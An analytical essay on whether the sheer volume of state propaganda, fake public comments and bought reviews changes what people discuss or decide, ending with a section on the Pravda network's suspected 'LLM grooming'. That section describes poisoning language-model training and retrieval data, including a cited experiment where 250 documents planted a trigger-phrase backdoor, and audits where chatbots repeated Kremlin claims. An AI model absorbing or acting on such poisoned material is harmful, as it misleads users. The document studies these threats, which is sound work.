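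A random sample of 200 posts contained no arguments with critics or taunts of foreign countries. About 80% of the full set was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Similar accounts in 100 other counties posted much the same mixture, with 64% cheerleading and about 8% taunting or argument.

To check whether they had found the right accounts, the researchers posed as ordinary users and asked the owners if they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Of the owners who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of the posters known from the leak and 19% of a sample of other users. Only 6.5% of the people the researchers contacted replied.

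King and colleagues estimate that the government fabricated about 448 million posts in 2013. They started from the 30,215 leaked posts that fell within a single year. Only 202 of the 1,031 suspicious accounts they knew of in Zhanggong appeared in the leak, so they scaled up:

30,215 × 1,031 / 202 ≈ 154,000 posts a year, or 0.531 per internet user in the district

They extended this rate first to the province and then to the country, but they seem to have used two different figures for the number of internet users in Jiangxi, about 20 million in one step and 14.68 million in the next. Applying Zhanggong's rate directly to China's 618 million internet users gives about 328 million posts. Both totals are extrapolated from a single district, so neither is precise, but the output was enormous by either estimate.

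The fake posts were still a small share of Chinese social media posts. The researchers estimate that 212 million of them were on commercial sites, which carried about 80 billion posts in total, so roughly one post in 380 was fake. (They give one in 178, which appears to include the fake posts on government sites.) If they had been spread evenly over the year, so few posts could hardly have crowded out anything.

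### Did the posts distract anybody?

The posts weren't spread evenly. They came in bursts, and the largest ones in the leaked archive include these:

| Occasion | Leaked posts | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qingming, the tomb-sweeping festival, 2013 | More than 18,000 | Veterans and martyrs |
| Riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, 2013 | 1,100 | The "China Dream" slogan, local economic development |
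| A major Communist Party meeting, November 2013 | More than 3,400 | The meeting and its plans for reform |
| Just after an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi, 2014 | 3,500 | Good governance, people's livelihood |
| Martyrs' Day, 2014 | 3,500 | National heroes |

The emails about the Shanshan riots are the best evidence of intent. At 5.30 p.m., the district circulated a message highlighting three popular posts about Xinjiang and calling the incident terrorism. By 8 p.m. it had reported to the city government that it had created hundreds of posts, which had nothing to do with the riots. Workers also received emailed instructions to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events". Chinese officials use "emergency events" to mean events that might bring crowds onto the streets.

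The rest of the pattern is harder to interpret, because the two bursts that followed violence account for only about 11% of the leaked posts, while the Qingming festival alone accounts for about 41%. King and colleagues argue that Qingming was also a sensitive time, because Chinese people have used it to protest and to remember those who died in the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. That's plausible, but a propaganda office would probably have praised martyrs on a day for honouring the dead even if it had expected no trouble.

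King and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure whether the posts shifted anyone's attention. They reason that because attention is limited, a huge burst of irrelevant posts must distract people at least a little.

A rough calculation suggests it may have been very little. Their figures imply that the average Chinese internet user wrote about 130 posts a year, so Zhanggong's 290,000 users would have written about 100,000 a day. The leaked burst after the riots was about 1% of that, or 5% if the accounts missing from the leak posted as much as the others. Of the 498 leaked accounts on Weibo (a Chinese platform similar to Twitter), 202 had ten followers or fewer, although such accounts can also reach people by commenting under popular posts.

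In *Censored* (2018), Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, treats flooding as a form of censorship. She distinguishes it from fear, which stops people from speaking by threatening to punish them, and from friction, which makes information slow or awkward to reach, for example by blocking a website. Flooding surrounds the unwelcome information with material that is easier to find. Because it leaves that information in place, it avoids the anger readers may feel when they notice that a post has vanished.

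This explains why a government might like the method, but the method depends on readers who won't make much effort. Someone whose brother lives in Shanshan will scroll past posts about martyrs to find out what happened there. China also deletes posts that might help people organise, so if talk about a riot dies down after a burst of government posts, the deletions may be the reason. To separate the effects of flooding and deletion, researchers would have to compare similar incidents where officials did and did not flood the discussion, and track what ordinary users kept reading and writing about.

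So there is good evidence that officials tried to distract people at chosen moments, but no evidence that they succeeded. If they did succeed, the timing of the posts and the pages where they appeared would have mattered much more than the number posted each year.

### Eleven stories about Zelenskyy

Researchers have come closer to measuring an effect for Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the story about Zelenskyy's yachts. It specialises in narrative laundering, which means planting an invented story and passing it through intermediaries until its origin is hard to trace and real people repeat it. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) first described the campaign, and Microsoft later named it.

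In an early example, *The Nation*, a Nigerian news website, claimed in October 2023 that Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, had spent $1 million on Cartier jewellery in New York and got a sales assistant fired. Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian 'narrative laundering'* describes the story as a complete fabrication that Russian influencers created and spread. Other stories claimed that she and her husband owned a villa in Egypt and a Bugatti. American sites such as the fake DC Weekly published some of the stories, and chatbots have since repeated some.

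Darren Linvill, Patrick Warren and their co-authors measured what such stories did to public conversation in *Measuring the Impact of State-Sponsored Narrative Laundering*, published in the journal PNAS in 2026. They followed 11 stories about extravagant purchases over a year and a half. As the two explained to Jackson and Hendrix, they relied on the fact that most of the stories contained a word that nobody had previously connected with Zelenskyy. Before the operation invented the shopping trip, practically no posts mentioned both him and Cartier, and it's hard to repeat the story without using the word. So for each story they could calculate

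story's share = posts mentioning Zelenskyy and the keyword / all posts mentioning Zelenskyy

and compare the weeks before its release with the week after. They needed only the number of matching posts, which many commercial tools supply, and they read a large sample in full to make sure that the counts weren't misleading. On average, the stories made up about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy on X in the week after their release. In an earlier article, Linvill and Warren (2025), in *Ukraine*, reported that the lies came up in as much as a third of the conversation about the couple on the best days.

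This method makes it unusually easy to judge what would have happened without the operation. Researchers can't know how Americans would have voted in 2016 without the trolls, but they can be fairly sure that hardly anybody would have linked Zelenskyy with Cartier if the operation hadn't done so first. The method therefore provides much stronger evidence than a list of famous people who repeated a story.

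It is weaker evidence that the stories pushed other subjects aside. Suppose that in one week 100,000 posts mention Zelenskyy and 8,000 of them are about the yacht. The yacht's share is 8% whether those posts replaced 8,000 about the war or were written in addition to the other 92,000. Some may also have come from people who complain about Ukrainian corruption every week and now had a new example. CBS News notes that the stories play on existing concerns and documented reports about corruption in Ukraine.

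A keyword count also includes people who mock or debunk the story, and any fake accounts that repeat it. The researchers also tracked Google searches for the stories, which partly addresses this problem. Someone who searches for Zelenskyy's yacht has at least noticed the story, though they may be looking for a fact-check.

The average for everything Storm-1516 has invented could also be well below 8%, because Linvill describes these 11 stories as very well documented, and stories that flopped are less likely to be. The 8% is a share of the talk about one man on one platform for one week, which is much less than 8% of political conversation.

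Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that any marketing company would celebrate such a result, and that the operation wants to change what people talk about rather than what they think. The first claim seems fair, but the second is an inference about motives, and a leak from another Russian contractor suggests a somewhat different aim. *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes an internal report by the Social Design Agency, the firm behind much of Doppelgänger, which documents an effort to discredit Zelenskyy with a fake story about luxury property abroad. Discrediting him means changing what people think of him. What people talk about may be the outcome researchers can measure best rather than the one the sponsor wants most. Linvill and Warren accept that nobody knows the operation's real impact. Support for Ukraine has slipped among American conservatives,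 who often give reasons similar to those in the Russian stories, but they could have got those reasons elsewhere.

### Volume or well-placed influencers?

Linvill and Warren traced the spread of a video showing men in Ukrainian uniforms shooting and burning a mannequin dressed in a Trump T-shirt and red hat. A new account posted it in a Russian-language channel on the chat platform Discord nearly two weeks before the 2024 US election. It then passed through a fake Telegram channel, a Ukrainian separatist politician and a Russian state media page.

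The video spread widely only after the election, when two influential X accounts shared it. The first, MyLordBebo, which Linvill and Warren believe belongs to a network of influencers recruited for Russia, got nearly 100,000 views. The second, @OCanonist, posted it 26 minutes later and got 12.4 million.

The content hardly changed as it spread, so the accounts that shared it seem to have made the difference. The timing may also have helped. Trump had just won the election, which made a video of Ukrainians burning his effigy much more newsworthy than it had been in October.

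Other figures suggest that Storm-1516 reaches a wide audience with rather few stories. In February 2026 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, reported that 34 of the operation's claims about France and Germany had appeared in about 175,000 posts and articles and drawn 274 million views on X, or about 8 million per claim. The number of posts could still matter, since each claim was repeated about 5,000 times on average. But once real people start repeating a story, the number of posts is partly a result of its success, so we can't treat it as the cause.

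By contrast, Operation Overload spreads its fake videos mostly through its own accounts. City Desk's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025) describes an analysis by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that X had removed fewer than 20% of the operation's posts, but that most still got little attention, even those about fake assassination plots. The exception was a video that Elon Musk shared. It carried the logo of the entertainment channel E! News and claimed that the American aid agency USAID had paid millions of dollars for celebrities to visit Ukraine.

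Joseph Bodnar, of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, told Oremus and Jiménez that if one video in 100 gets traction, the operation has achieved its goal. That may be worthwhile if each video costs almost nothing, but in this case the successful video depended on a man with an enormous following on a platform he owns.

Storm-1516 now seems to be relying on volume too. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that it produced fake stories in the first quarter of 2026 at twice the rate of a year earlier. Maitland and Lee (2025), in *400 and Counting*, found that Russian influence operations, led by Storm-1516, had overtaken official state media as a source of false claims about the war in NewsGuard's database. Both figures measure output, but the rare-keyword method could show whether twice as many stories took up twice as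 much of the conversation or merely competed with one another. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes the operation's attempts to undermine confidence in the Baltic countries' ability to defend themselves.

Perhaps the best test is the EU's 2022 ban on Russian state outlets, which took propaganda away. *Censorship in Democracy* (2026) examines the ban using 677,780 tweets by 146,633 people in seven European countries, some inside the EU and some outside it. The researchers compared how tweets changed in the two groups, so that the effects of war news, which reached both, would largely cancel out. The ban reduced pro-Russian tweets by EU users by 13.6%. The share of EU users' tweets about the outlets' five main topics of the day fell by 17%.

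This suggests that the outlets had been influencing what people talked about. Other pro-Russian accounts did not fill the gap, either by tweeting more or by getting more engagement. If bulk posting could easily replace an established audience, they should have been able to. However, the ban also signalled official disapproval, so some people may have felt less comfortable tweeting about these topics and stopped, even if they could still find the material.

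Where stories are placed therefore explains the agenda-setting results better than how many are produced. Heute's *Studie zeigt ganzes Ausmaß der Desinformation auf X* (2026) reports that, in a study of millions of posts about the Ukraine war, a tiny group of accounts spread a large part of the disinformation. But nobody has randomly assigned which stories influencers receive, and influencers presumably pick ones they expect to do well.

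Influencers also pick stories that suit them. Brookings' *Echoes across the airwaves* examined 1,885 episodes of popular American political podcasts from the first year of the invasion of Ukraine and found that hosts and guests rarely endorsed pro-Kremlin stories. When such stories did circulate, it was mostly because they fitted an American culture-war dispute. A sponsor gains little from a well-placed influencer if the story doesn't interest the influencer's followers.

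### When journalists quote trolls

A troll can also get into the news without inventing a story. In *The Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, Lukito, Suk and colleagues studied tweets by the Internet Research Agency that American news outlets had embedded in their articles. In most cases, journalists had used them as *vox populi*, quoting the tweet for its opinion, taking its author for an ordinary Twitter user, and placing it among other tweets meant to represent what the public thought.

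When a newspaper quotes a troll's post as the view of an ordinary American, that single post can reach the paper's whole readership, even if the troll has few followers. It can give readers a mistaken idea of what other people think, even if they disagree with it.

Volume could help here, because a journalist who searches for reactions to an event is more likely to find a troll if there are many of them. But the journalist needs only a few quotable tweets, and the study didn't test whether busier accounts got quoted more. It shows that troll posts got into the news, but not how readers reacted to them.

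State media can do the same thing on purpose. In *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, Renée DiResta describes Russian state-linked outlets that embedded tweets as evidence from supposed journalists whom Russian troll factories had invented. The outlet's audience sees what looks like an independent witness, so one good persona may have more effect than a thousand extra posts.

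### Does a flood of falsehoods make people distrust true news?

Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024), in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, tested something close to Paul and Matthews's idea that propaganda can work by confusing people. In two online experiments, they asked 2,735 Americans to rate the accuracy of headlines, and randomly varied the share of false headlines each person saw from 17% to 83%. The 49,158 ratings average about 18 per person, so the number of false headlines a person saw ranged from about three to about 15.

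People who saw a higher share of false headlines came to trust the news less. But they did not rate the headlines as less accurate, and they were no worse at telling true from false. They also became more confident in this ability, without good reason. This fits the idea that falsehoods erode trust, but counts against the idea that they leave people unable to judge individual stories. Confusion would presumably have made people less confident.

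The experiment's conditions were also far more extreme than ordinary life. Some studies suggest that false news makes up less than 1% of the news people consume. If someone sees one false story for every 99 true ones, a campaign would have to show them about 20 times as many false stories to reach even the lowest share in the experiment, and nearly 500 times as many to reach the highest. Publishing 500 times as much wouldn't guarantee that people saw 500 times as much, as the YouTube channels with no subscribers showed. Participants also couldn't choose what they saw, whereas most people can leave a feed that has filled up with rubbish.

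Another limitation is that everybody saw the same number of headlines, so people who got more false ones also got fewer true ones, and we can't tell which change lowered their trust. Testing the two changes together is relevant to a government that both spreads falsehoods and blocks real news, but not to a foreign campaign that can only add material.

Outside the laboratory, *Misinformation in action* combined repeated surveys with records of what people did online. People who visited fake news sites came to trust mainstream media less, whichever party they supported. But moderates and conservatives who visited these sites had more confidence in political institutions while their own side was in power. General confusion should have lowered both kinds of trust. Readers of mostly right-leaning fake news seem instead to have learned whom to distrust, although people already losing faith in the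 media may also have been more likely to visit the sites.

The share of false material in a person's own news diet therefore seems to explain these results best. That share depends on reach and dose, so output would matter only by changing them.

### Alarm as a cause of distrust

Trust in news might also fall because people keep hearing that falsehoods are everywhere. Altay and Acerbi (2023) review research that suggests this. In one experiment, people who came across politicians and other public figures talking about "fake news" trusted the media less and believed true news less. Alarming stories about deepfakes (realistic videos made or altered by AI) made people more sceptical of real videos as well as fake ones. Altay and Acerbi add that part of the argument is unproven, because it isn't clear that alarming coverage makes people think misinformation is more common.

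Well-meant countermeasures may do similar harm. Lubag (2024), in *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust*, describes research in which warnings and fact-checks also lowered the credibility of accurate news. Warnings work by making people more suspicious, and people may then doubt accurate stories as well as false ones.

But Thorson (2024), in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, found that the effect depends on the news source. In two experiments, people who read news coverage of misinformation trusted news on social media less and print news more. Most such coverage blames social media, and readers apparently accepted this. If false stories really are more common on social media, some of this loss of trust is a sensible correction rather than damage. An overall measure of "trust in the news" would hide these opposite changes.

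If alarm does lower trust, a large number of fake accounts could help even a campaign that has almost no audience, mainly by making it more newsworthy. Alarm also makes surveys harder to interpret, because people often hear about a campaign and the alarm over it in the same month.

Operation Overload may be an attempt to exploit this. Oremus and Jiménez report Bodnar's view that people who fall for a fake video with a news outlet's logo may doubt the outlet's next real one. The operation also seems intended to waste the time of news organisations and fact-checkers. Each additional fake takes up staff hours, and a video made in minutes may take hours to debunk, so output could matter even if the public sees none of it. Fact-checkers can protect themselves by ignoring fakes that nobody is watching, if they can predict which ones will stay unwatched.

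## Can fake comments and reviews sway decisions by their number?

A regulator who invites comments from the public has to accept what arrives, and officials may count the letters for and against a rule, just as an online shop averages its customers' ratings. Fake comments and reviews don't have to find an audience first, unlike a fake video, which fact-checkers can ignore if nobody is watching it. So if the number of messages matters in its own right anywhere, it should matter here.

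### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadband, invited comments on its plan to repeal "net neutrality". These rules barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies extra for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated them and published the results in 2021. According to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, nearly 18 million were fake, and they came from both sides:

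| Who submitted them | Position | Fake comments |
|---|---|---|
| Companies working for Broadband for America, an industry group | For repeal | More than 8.5 million |
| A 19-year-old in California | Against repeal | More than 7.7 million |
| Unknown | Against repeal | More than 1.6 million |

Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 49 cents per fake comment. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

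Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the group hired six "lead generators", firms that collect and sell people's contact details. The firms were supposed to attract real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but they made up the responses and attached real people's names. One small advertising company claimed that more than 1.5 million people had agreed to comment. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* reports that none had. The company had copied about 1.4 million names from stolen records posted online, and most of the rest from an earlier campaign.

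Two middlemen stood between this company and Broadband for America. The attorney general found that the organisers had ignored warning signs, but no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud. The sponsors may therefore have been deceived too, like the Russian officials who paid for Doppelgänger. Three of the lead generators later agreed to pay $4.4 million, slightly more than the campaign had cost.

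The comments probably didn't change the decision. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, had voted against the rules in 2015 and proposed their repeal before the public commented. The commission approved the repeal three to two, along party lines. Slightly more of the fake comments supported the losing side, with about 9.3 million for keeping the rules and 8.5 million against. American agencies are also supposed to weigh the arguments in comments rather than count them as votes.

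But the industry may not have needed to change Pai's mind. According to internal documents, the aim was to give him "volume and intellectual cover". Without those 8.5 million comments, supporters of repeal would have looked heavily outnumbered. That might have made the decision harder to defend, but nobody has measured whether the cover helped.

### A close vote in Southern California

Twenty thousand emails may matter more to a local board than 8.5 million comments do to a national regulator. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have required manufacturers to pay a fee on gas appliances and to meet targets for zero-emission sales, starting at 30% in 2027 and rising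 to 90% in 2036.

More than 20,000 emails opposed rules proposed by a California air agency, where most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. The agency's board rejected the rules seven to five and sent them back to a committee.

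It isn't clear that AI wrote the emails. In Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, although the company offers tools that personalise messages. It is also unclear how many of the emails were fake. CiviClick said it had approached more than half a million people, so 20,000 genuine responses would have needed about 4% of them to take part.

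The agency's staff had reasons to suspect the emails were fake. One thanked their executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address. The staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, but only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about the one sent in their name.

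Even if those five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of forged emails would run from about 15% to 95%. They may not be typical, because people who discover a forgery in their own name may be more likely to answer. The check gives good reason to think that some emails were forged, but it isn't a reliable way to estimate how many.

No published account establishes whether the board knew about these doubts when it voted. Nastri discussed the investigation with the board in March 2026, nine months after the vote.

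The evidence that the emails influenced the vote comes mainly from people close to the decision. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced it. Klink said that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said so in a sponsored article, and as a consultant he benefits from a reputation for winning. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026), written by someone who watched the meeting, reports that many board members mentioned concerned citizens when explaining their votes.

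They had also heard from opponents in other ways. More than 200 people signed up to speak at the meeting, some for the rules and some against. Klink says that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The US attorney for the region had threatened legal action. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025) quotes one member who wanted to leave the matter to the market, and another who said that constituents were "ready to run him out of town". A third member, Manuel Perez, gave his reasons in his office's *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025). He cited the cost to homeowners and small businesses, strain on the electricity grid and the lack of support from city councils in his area, but did not mention the emails.

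All seven members who voted no held local office, so they would probably have heard objections from colleagues and voters even without CiviClick. But if two of them had voted yes, the result would have been reversed. The emails could have changed two votes, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the public hearing, the lobbying and the legal threat. It would help to know how each member intended to vote before the emails arrived.

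A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) says that at least ten people had emails about air pollution rules sent in their names without their consent. The Sierra Club had campaigned for the Southern California rules, but it took these cases from the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s reporting. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that Chevron had funded a group fighting the Bay Area's heating rules, and that the group claimed victory when regulators recommended a delay. That claim is again weak evidence of what caused the delay.

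### Do legislators answer letters written by AI?

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell, tested in 2020 whether officials treat AI-written letters differently from those written by people. Students wrote letters for and against policies on six issues, including gun control, taxes and education. The researchers trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on these letters to write similar ones. According to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, they sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3.

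The researchers reported for Brookings that response rates differed by 2% overall, and not at all on three of the six issues. Legislators and their staff evidently didn't screen out most of the machine's letters. Current models write much better than GPT-3, so a letter's style is probably an even poorer clue now to whether a machine wrote it.

But a reply doesn't show that a legislator's vote has changed, since an office may send the same polite answer to everybody. Each legislator also received only four or five letters on average, and the experiment compared who wrote them rather than how many arrived. It shows that a sponsor can replace human writers with AI, but not whether a thousand letters move a legislator more than ten.

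Officials can also expose forged messages by replying to them. Takemura describes two county commissioners in North Carolina who answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had never written to them.

### Buying stars on Amazon

The best evidence that fake messages can change decisions comes from online shopping. Researchers who study fake reviews usually have to guess which ones are fake. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) avoided much of this problem by sending research assistants into private online groups where Amazon sellers recruited people to buy and praise their products for pay. They recorded which products the sellers promoted and for how long, then tracked each product's reviews, ratings, prices and sales rank.

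*The Market for Fake Reviews* reports that buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in a product's average rating and number of reviews. Sellers of many kinds of products bought them, including some whose products already had high ratings and plenty of reviews.

A seller who buys reviews may also advertise more or cut the price, so sales might rise for other reasons. Researchers used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy to isolate the effect of the ratings, and found that manipulating them had a large effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products, apparently because buyers who had trusted the ratings were disappointed. The researchers concluded that most of the manipulation benefited low-quality products.

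Simple arithmetic explains part of this. If a product has N genuine reviews with an average of r stars, and the seller adds k fake five-star reviews, then

rise in average rating = k × (5 − r) / (N + k)

Suppose that the genuine average is 3.5 and the seller buys 20 reviews:

| Genuine reviews | Average before | Average after 20 fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.64 |
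| 2,000 | 3.5 | 3.51 |

The same purchase raises a product's rating far more when the product has few genuine reviews. But the gain fades as real customers post their own reviews. If the product with 20 genuine reviews then gets another 20 from disappointed buyers, averaging 2.5 stars, its rating falls from 4.25 to 3.67. The seller has to keep buying reviews to maintain the rating, or sell as much as possible before it drops.

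Shoppers are unusually easy to sway with fake reviews. A buyer choosing between two unfamiliar phone chargers has no old loyalties and little other information, so a small difference in stars may decide the purchase. A board member who has followed a rule for two years has many other sources of information. The Amazon results show that fake ratings can change decisions, but we can't infer from them how much 20,000 emails would influence a regulator.

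### When does a large number count as evidence?

When writing to officials takes effort, people rarely do it unless they care, so officials can reasonably pay attention to a full inbox. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, makes this argument in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. If AI reduces the effort to zero, he says, officials can no longer tell what matters to the public.

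Bayes' rule makes the argument more precise. An official who wants to know whether most residents oppose a rule should reason that

odds after the emails = odds before × P(emails if most oppose it) / P(emails if most don't)

where P stands for probability. Suppose the official starts with even odds. If 20,000 emails would arrive with a probability of 20% when most residents oppose the rule, and 1% when they don't, the odds rise to 20 to 1. Now suppose that any company with something to lose can buy the emails, so that the probabilities are 60% and 50%. The odds rise only to 1.2 to 1, and the official has learned almost nothing.

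Officials who haven't noticed the change will still treat the emails as strong evidence, while those who have may start to ignore genuine letters too. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Planning Magazine that AI comments make all comments less credible, and that the safeguards agencies add in response will discourage people from taking part. Either result could help a sponsor whose opponents have more real supporters.

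### Which defences would work?

The attorney general's report recommended that agencies block unauthorised bulk submissions, that advocacy groups obtain people's consent, and that legislators strengthen the law against deceptive comments. There is little evidence on how well these measures work in practice, but the known cases show what each measure would have caught.

Looking for repeated text is the easiest check to defeat. Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that investigators caught the FCC fraud because it was fairly crude, and that AI would make it possible to mass-produce comments that seem genuine. Language patterns and technical data helped alert the staff in Southern California, but a more careful sender could avoid leaving such clues.

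Some planners suggest requiring commenters to give a ZIP code, which deters few real people. But that requirement wouldn't have stopped the lead generators, who already had names and addresses. Asking each person to confirm a comment through an address the agency already trusts would be harder to evade, however well AI wrote the text. If the sender supplies the address, a forger can create one and confirm the comment from it. Contacting people afterwards is slow and may be inconclusive. When the agency tried this, only 3% of those it contacted replied.

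Charging a fee would be the most direct way to deter bulk senders. An Irish office that hears appeals over requests for environmental information charges €50 per appeal. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that the office also stopped taking appeals by email, partly to cut down on long, error-filled AI submissions. One official doubted that this would help, because people could paste the same text into the web form. The fee is a bigger obstacle, since 20,000 appeals would cost €1 million, while 20,000 comments at the FCC campaign's price would cost about $10,000. But a €50 fee for commenting on a public rule would also deter many real people.

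A California law signed in September 2026 forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI to help with their own comments, provided they don't send far more than an ordinary person would. The ban wouldn't cover the lead generators' method of copying names from a database unless they also used AI, although other laws might.

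The law also lets agencies use detection tools that California requires large AI companies to offer. That requirement covers audio, images and video, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), so the companies don't have to provide a tool that works on typed comments. Two civil liberties groups opposed an earlier version of the bill because they thought it would hinder participation and do little about fraud. Legislators later added the ban on false representation, which partly addresses that objection.

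Agencies could also measure public opinion with surveys instead of counting comments. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents has a margin of error of about three percentage points, if enough of them answer, and a sponsor can't easily add people to the sample. Officials could then read the comments for facts and arguments they had missed. A sponsor who sent the same argument 20,000 times would gain little, although staff would still have to sort through the copies.

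## Does flooding the web change what chatbots say?

A web page that nobody visits may still influence people if a chatbot finds it and repeats its claims, just as a fake comment to a regulator can count even if the public never reads it. A Russian network called Pravda publishes about 10,000 articles a day but has almost no human readers, and some researchers suspect that the articles are meant for machines.

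### Two routes into an answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to predict text from huge collections of writing. Much of this training data comes from the open web. Common Crawl, a public archive, releases roughly 2 billion pages every month. Developers filter such collections, remove duplicates and train their models on what is left.

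The other route is retrieval. Many chatbots search the web when someone asks a question and base the answer on some of the results. A page can affect answers within hours of going online, whereas a model may not learn from it in training for a year or more.

A chatbot that searches the web reads only a few pages, so another 10,000 propaganda articles may make no difference if reliable outlets have covered the subject, but one article may be enough to change the answer if nobody else has. Such a subject is called a data void, a search topic with so little reliable material that poor sources fill the results. In training, a model learns from all the text that gets through the filters, so a campaign's share of the text on a subject should matter more. Removing duplicates from the training data limits what a campaign can gain by posting the same article on 100 websites.

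Developers can block a website from search results at any time, but DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) warns that they would have to retrain a model to remove what it has already learned. DFRLab cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters. But those documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase that appeared nowhere else in the training data, so the phrase was a kind of data void. Changing a model's answer about the war in Ukraine is probably much harder, because the model has also learned from a vast number of other articles about the war.

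### A network with hardly any readers

The Pravda network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French government agency, exposed it in 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network publishes only material copied or translated from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, on about 150 websites in dozens of languages.

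NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the Pravda network published an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours. Two of its English-language sites had only about 1,000 visitors a month each, compared with 14.4 million for RT's website. Its accounts on X had an average of 23 followers. If all 150 sites had as few visitors as those two, the whole network would get about one visitor for every two articles it published.

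In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, argued in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* that the network "appears to be set up" to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content, a tactic the group calls "LLM grooming". A month earlier John Mark Dougan, the former US Marine who founded the fake news site DC Weekly, told a conference in Moscow that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

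This is plausible, but it's an inference from the network's behaviour. Dougan's speech shows that propagandists had thought of the idea, but it doesn't show that Pravda's operators were acting on it. The operators publish site maps that help crawlers find every article, but so do ordinary websites that want to appear in Google. The network may also exist because somebody is paid by the number of articles, and the leaked files on Doppelgänger suggest that this can happen.

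The Pravda network's articles can also reach chatbots through better-known websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. Nearly four-fifths of the links were on Russian and Ukrainian pages.

### Why do the audits disagree?

Researchers test chatbots by asking them about false claims and scoring the answers. In NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, ten chatbots repeated claims spread by the Pravda network about a third of the time. A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a rate of only 5% across four chatbots (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

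The results of more recent tests differ just as much. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard in which six chatbots debunked false claims about three-quarters of the time. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates the risk of disinformation on news sites, then commissioned a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that both repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers.

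| Audit | Size | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots, 450 answers | 15 false claims spread by Pravda, with neutral, leading and malicious prompts for each | Repeating the claim as fact or with only a note of caution | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | 13 prompts: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
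| NPR, July 2026 | 6 chatbots, 180 answers | 15 recent claims from Russia, China and Iran, with a neutral and a leading question for each | Anything less than a clear debunking | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 models, 128 answers each | Claims on Kremlin-aligned sites with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even if the answer also disputed it | 70% and 71% |

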